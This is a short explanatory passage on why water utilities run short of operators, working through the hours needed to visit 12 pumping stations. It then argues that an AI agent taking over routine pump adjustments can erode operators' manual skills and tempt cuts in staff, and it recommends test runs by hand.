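Staffing is one likely reason. Suppose a water company has 12 pumping stations, and someone has to visit each one every four hours to read the gauges and adjust the pumps. At 40 minutes per visit, including the drive, the 72 daily visits take 48 hours of work. Four operators could just cover that by working 12-hour shifts with no days off, which they might manage for two days but not for two months.

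Even an agent that makes no mistakes can worsen the operator shortage. If it handles routine adjustments well, operators get less practice, and CISA warns that they may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. The company may also decide that it needs only three operators. Before deciding that, it should run the stations by hand for a few days, with the agent and outside connections switched off, to see how many people that takes.
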